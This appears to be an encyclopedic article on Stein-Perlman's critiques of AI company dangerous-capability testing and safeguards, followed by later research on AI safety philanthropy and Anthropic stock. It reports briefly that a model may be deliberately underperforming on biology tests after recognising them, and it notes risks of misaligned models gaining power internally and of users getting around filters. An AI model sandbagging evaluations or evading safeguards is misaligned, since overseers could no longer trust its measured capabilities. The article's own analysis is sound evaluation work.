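Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Under the rule called pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so it passes about 65% of the time under pass@10, compared with 10% under pass@1. The gain is smaller if the 10% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. For example, a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others scores 10% under either rule.

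Stein-Perlman preferred that tests of AI research skill give models several attempts, because real users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. This argument is most convincing for software, where running the program often shows whether it works, and weaker where a failed attempt is expensive or a user can't recognize the right answer. Anthropic had once planned to use pass@10 for a different reason, that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate easily. When DeepMind allowed several attempts on its one test of AI research skill, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

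Anthropic later used pass@1 on a software repair test. Stein-Perlman thought this was unreasonable, but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed, and admitted not yet being able to state that person's view in terms they would accept. A company could avoid much of the dispute by publishing both figures.

### Replies to the June post

No company replied in the comments. A commenter called sanxiyn agreed that companies were underestimating their models' hacking skills. Sanxiyn reported that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws, which sanxiyn's team was disclosing at the time, but gave no details that readers could check.

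Noosphere89 defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that tests rarely require a model to remember a long project or learn as it works, so a model can do very well on them and still have limited practical use. This is a good reason not to infer danger from a high score, but it doesn't supply the argument for safety that the companies had left out. Noosphere89 also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how it decided which models were dangerous.

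Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered, and opened the comments by asking "So what?" and answering "I don't know." Good tests are supposed to warn a company in time to respond, but Stein-Perlman didn't expect the results to change companies' decisions much, and therefore asked companies only to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. These steps would take less work than better elicitation and real accountability.

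### From "the model cannot" to "our safeguards prevent it"

By the end of summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their argument and were saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections, which it called a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July and then, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*, with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August.

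A developer can argue that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) described companies as moving from the first argument to the second. "Load-bearing" means that the claim of safety depends on the safeguards.

The second argument demands more of a company because the company has to show that two defenses hold against people trying to defeat them. Filters must block dangerous answers when people use the model through the company's own service. Security must keep criminals from stealing the model's weights, since anyone who has them can remove the filters. Stein-Perlman's verdicts in August 2025 were mixed. The security levels in the table come from a five-level scale by the research organization RAND. Stein-Perlman thought level 3 was appropriate for the models of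 the time.

| Company | Evidence about filters | Security claim | Stein-Perlman's view of the security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent test results | Protects against organized crime and corporate spies, with an exception for many insiders | Adequate if true, but the exception is dubious |
| OpenAI | A reasonable plan and decent test results | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Probably slightly above level 2 |
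| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Level 2 | Believable but too low |
| xAI | Mentions "filters" without explaining them | Protects against motivated thieves other than states | Very implausible |

Anthropic added the exception for insiders just before it had to meet its own standard. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company couldn't have met the standard without the exception. He argued that the exception matters because many outside attackers could hack an insider.

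OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Agent show why even decent filters leave room for doubt. The model's training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of the inputs in two test sets, and a separate monitor caught 84% in another. If the 88% and 84% applied to the same requests and the two layers failed independently, about 2% of requests would get through (0.12 × 0.16), and a person who kept trying would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 36 attempts. Real failures aren't independent, and OpenAI also bans offenders. But Stein-Perlman expected banned users to open new accounts, and he thought the weakest assumption was that nobody would find a lasting way around the safeguards.

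*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends reporting test results both with safeguards on and with them off. Either set alone would hide part of the risk, because the first shows whether the safeguards work and the second shows how much harm could follow if they fail.

Filters also block harmless requests. In the comments, Kaj Sotala said he was asking Claude Opus about a fictional galactic empire when the conversation cut off mid-sentence, apparently because the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter.

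Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem, since companies largely know how to prevent it and could withdraw a model from wide use if the danger became obvious. Misaligned models and the theft of model weights by states seemed much harder problems, so poor performance on misuse was a bad sign for both. Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, and Stein-Perlman didn't think it was on track to do so in time. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind also allowed for weaker protections if competitors failed to match them.

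### Reporting in 2026

xAI has since begun testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This did not raise its overall standing: three months later the Future of Life Institute moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

OpenAI now makes it clearer which tests matter. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess particular danger levels separately from "additional informational assessments". It also has sections on threat modeling, the study of how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's "Critical" level for hacking concretely, as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

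The ratings have also risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement, and praises the company for admitting the self-improvement rating. Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that OpenAI was ruling out dangerous capabilities without justification. That complaint applies much less to a model with these ratings, and most of the argument for safety now depends on the safeguards.

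OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, almost the same words that Stein-Perlman had found uninformative a year earlier. But the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside tester SecureBio, found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

Outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra had a clearer effect. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access about three weeks before the release, including to a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with the external filters off rarely refused one set of hazardous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. SecureBio could find it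 only because it had the kind of access that Stein-Perlman had said in 2024 that evaluators needed.

OpenAI has also extended its safeguards to the period before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. The monitoring addresses the risk that a misaligned model gains power while its developer is using it internally, which worried Stein-Perlman more than misuse. In September the company had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases (complete, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an "aspirational north star".

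The law may provide some accountability. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Elicitation has also become harder in a way that the 2025 criticisms barely addressed. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, and its results on one group of biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may be deliberately underperforming. Giving a model better tools and ten attempts instead of one can make up for accidental failures, but it helps little if the model holds back every time.

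## From company scrutiny to research for donors, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, shortly after publishing the post on safeguards, Stein-Perlman announced on AI Lab Watch's home page that maintenance had stopped and that Stein-Perlman might "return or hand it off to someone else in the future". Stein-Perlman gave no reason and named no successor, and neither has become public since.

### What companies asked of lawmakers

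The project's newsletter also stopped that month. Its last issue, "AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)", turned from how companies test their models to what they want from governments. "Strong regulation is not on the table", wrote Stein-Perlman in the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter, adding that every US frontier AI company opposed it to some degree. On weaker rules the companies differed:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
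|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Neutral on the final version | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Elon Musk endorsed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Opposed | – | Mild praise after it passed the legislature | – |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Opposed | Supported | Supported, with a light federal framework | Supported | – |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

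According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all lobbied against the part of the EU's AI Act behind the European code, while seeming to avoid public opposition. Signing the code therefore doesn't mean that a company wanted the law.

Anthropic comes out best in the table, but Stein-Perlman thought people gave it too much credit here, as they did for its Trust. Anthropic had written to California's governor that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. Stein-Perlman argued that someone who thinks a bill is only slightly better than nothing may reasonably reject it and hope for a better one, as the governor did. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's own proposals were better for safety than its rivals', but that it basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency.

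Stein-Perlman was unsure how much the bills mattered. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which trade groups for the large technology companies opposed, looked too weak to Stein-Perlman to make a real difference. But experts whom Stein-Perlman trusted were more hopeful, and Stein-Perlman deferred to them "for reasons I don't really understand".

The post also covered three new super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future supposedly had more than $100 million and involved two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane. Meta had supposedly put tens of millions into each of the others, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Stein-Perlman made a prediction based on its backers' past conduct that Leading the Future, then only weeks old, would campaign deceptively.

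### Advising donors

Stein-Perlman then worked on AI safety in US politics, partly by advising donors. In a note for Giving Tuesday, Stein-Perlman called Alex Bores's campaign for Congress the best donation opportunity and also recommended Scott Wiener's. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Wiener had written both California bills. Stein-Perlman and some friends also had private recommendations that they considered about four times as good as well-regarded nonprofits such as METR. Outsiders can't check such advice the way they could check the scorecard's entries.

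Stein-Perlman's EA Forum account also has posts from late 2025 on how political donations can hurt a career and on donation taxes, though other people may have written them.

The main public record of the new work is *SHUT UP AND MULTIPLY*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts named after a slogan for trusting expected value calculations over intuition. In the series, Stein-Perlman describes the current job as prioritization research for AI safety philanthropy, focused on projects that could absorb very large sums.

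The series opens with *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, which Stein-Perlman published on 23 March 2026. It advises grantmakers to look for outstanding projects instead of agonizing over borderline ones. Finding and funding a $1 million project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the least effective project still worth funding gains the equivalent of $9 million. Correctly approving a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as that least effective project gains only $500,000.

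Stein-Perlman's small team quantifies nearly everything and relies heavily on the numbers. Stein-Perlman knew of no other team that did so and thought most people were right not to, because their rough calculations are often worse than intuition. One commenter also doubted such calculations but trusted Stein-Perlman's thinking enough to want to hear more. In later comments, Stein-Perlman recommended estimating a project's value from a few separate scenarios, because people who draw a smooth probability curve tend to be careless about its upper end, which can determine most of the expected value. Stein-Perlman also warned that many of the observations in the grantmaker post came from reasoning rather than experience.

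### A fortune in Anthropic stock

In a later post, Stein-Perlman estimated that philanthropists would give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Stein-Perlman expected over $100 billion, in today's value, to become available for AI safety eventually, and thought that most of the wealth of longtermist donors was in Anthropic stock.

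The estimate for Anthropic multiplies each group's share of the company by the portion that Stein-Perlman expects to reach good AI safety work:

| Owners | Share of Anthropic | Portion reaching good safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The total is about 7.5%, which Stein-Perlman lowered to 7%. Stein-Perlman called these "quick guesses" and asked readers not to defer to them. The total depends most on the figure for staff. If only 7% of their stock reached good safety work, the total would fall to about 5.7%. Stein-Perlman also mentioned "another reasonable person" who put all the money available for AI safety at about $40 billion.

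Anthropic has since gone public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November by selling shares at $83 each. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, 7% of which is $105 billion. The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day, when the same 7% would have been worth over $140 billion.

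In the spring, Stein-Perlman guessed that Anthropic would be worth about $900 billion if it went public at the end of the year. The timing was about right, but the valuation was too low. Stein-Perlman also expected that staff could sell only a tiny amount for the first six months, but they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Restrictions on other shares end later, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the dates as the earliest possible.

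Stein-Perlman thinks donors should sell most of their Anthropic stock as soon as they can and reinvest the money. The main reason is that other AI investments could return more, mostly through leverage (investing with borrowed money). The other reason would hold even if returns were equal. Longtermist donors as a group will be rich if Anthropic does very well and short of money if it does badly, so a dollar held elsewhere will matter more if it does badly. Stein-Perlman considered the first reason about five times as important as the second, but some collaborators disputed it.

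Stein-Perlman cited a rough estimate, made with Anthropic's Claude, that selling a tenth of the company over six months would lower the price by 8%. If the founders sold heavily, they might also shake investors' confidence or weaken their own control of the company. Their special voting share has since removed most of the worry about control.

One commenter expected Anthropic's shareholders to direct most of their donations to "inoffensive safety research" that AI companies would have done anyway, because people who own the stock tend to think that building advanced AI is acceptable. Another replied that Anthropic's leaders seem to favor somewhat slower progress, and quoted the company's statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause. The first commenter then made a narrower claim, that the shareholders won't fund efforts to bring about a pause because they are too optimistic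 about getting through the transition without one. Stein-Perlman's estimate already includes a large discount of this kind. Stein-Perlman guessed that staff had pledged 65% of their stock to charity, but the estimate counts only 14% as well spent.

### How much can nonprofits use?

Stein-Perlman argued that AI safety nonprofits could use only a small part of this fortune. Suppose they spend $1.5 billion a year now, their spending grows 1.6-fold each year, and the money set aside for them doubles each year. A dollar invested today will pay for 2ᵗ dollars of spending in t years, so the cost today of all future spending, in billions of dollars, is

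∫₀^∞ 1.5 × (1.6/2)ᵗ dt = 1.5 / ln(2/1.6) ≈ 6.7

Stein-Perlman rounded this up to $7 billion. The result is unstable, as Stein-Perlman said, because 1.6 is close to 2. Changing either rate a little can multiply the cost (in billions of dollars):

| Yearly growth in spending | Investments grow 1.7-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 7.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.6-fold | 24.7 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
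| 1.8-fold | No limit | 14.2 | 4.6 |

When spending grows faster than the investments, no fixed sum can pay for it forever. If spending grew 1.6-fold a year and investments earned an ordinary 10%, even eight years would cost about $76 billion. But nonprofits would then be spending $64 billion a year by the end, which seems far beyond what they could manage. Their limited ability to grow is a better reason to expect money to be left over than the assumption that investments will double every year.

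### Can the investments grow that fast?

Stein-Perlman claimed that a donor who invests very intelligently, aggressively and without paying tax could increase their expected share of the world's wealth 400-fold before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. When a commenter asked for a defense, Stein-Perlman called the figure "pretty unstable" and admitted not having justified it, but outlined an argument. AI companies might grow from 4% of global wealth to 60%, which would give an average AI investor a 15-fold gain. Leverage and better investment choices would have to multiply that gain by about another 27 to reach 400-fold.

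Stein-Perlman had also written that certain hedge funds were growing about fivefold a year. One commenter thought this was off by more than a factor of ten. Stein-Perlman named two funds, Situational Awareness LP and VARA, and another commenter replied that VARA's returns were far lower.

Commenters also pointed out that a strategy that works for a small fund may fail with hundreds of billions of dollars, because there are only so many good investments. Stein-Perlman's own figures support this point. Anthropic then made up just under 0.3% of global wealth. If the 7% of the company meant for AI safety grew 400-fold as a share of global wealth, these donors would own about 8% of the world's wealth. Leverage also adds risk, because an investor who borrows as much as they own loses everything if the investments halve in value.

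One reader worried that some of these investments would speed up AI development, for example by funding better chips. Another thought that buying public stocks had little direct effect, but that owning them gives people a reason to hope for an AI boom and play down the risks. Stein-Perlman has disclosed an AI-focused portfolio that returned about 65% a year before tax over five years. Readers may want to consider this because those years cover nearly all of Stein-Perlman's work on AI companies. The disclosure does not list the holdings, and AI Lab Watch gave the publicly traded companies low scores. A forecast of 65% a year is much less favorable than doubling, and would raise the $6.7 billion estimate to about $49 billion.

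### Buying computing power

If nonprofits can't use most of the money, donors need something else to spend it on. Stein-Perlman's main candidate is computing power during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do much of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. Donors would pay for AI systems to do safety research and for the experiments and training runs this requires.

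Stein-Perlman compares options in millionths of the value of preventing an AI takeover. An extra $1 million for nonprofits now is worth about 1.5 of these units, and $1 million saved for computing power is worth about 0.4, or perhaps 1 if donors invest it better. Nonprofits are therefore better per dollar, but computing power could absorb tens of billions of dollars. At 0.4 units per million, $20 billion would be worth as much as lowering the chance of a takeover by 0.8 percentage points. Stein-Perlman tentatively expected to spend most of the money on computing power if in charge of all AI safety philanthropy.

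Stein-Perlman called these numbers "very unstable" and acknowledged that donors might not be able to buy the computing power or use it well. They would also need access to strong models, which Stein-Perlman thought more likely if Anthropic was in the lead. According to *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money to improve AI safety*, an essay by another writer, safety researchers outside the companies don't feel very short of computing power, while those inside say they benefit greatly from having a lot of it. The writer suspects that the outside researchers haven't imagined what they could do with more, but adds that they may also lack the infrastructure to use it.

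A more distant possibility is buying control of other galaxies after an intelligence explosion, if property rights survive and wealth can still buy such things. In the spring, Stein-Perlman planned a post called "Buying galaxies is not cost-effective". The later estimate values the idea at about 0.5 units per million, assuming the money's share of global wealth first grows 150-fold. It describes the idea as unlikely to be possible but decent in expectation.

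Stein-Perlman advised donors that the community should spend faster, because good opportunities remain and much more money will arrive later. But Stein-Perlman advised individuals who know little about their options to wait, because almost all of Stein-Perlman's friends wished they had saved the money they donated until they knew more.
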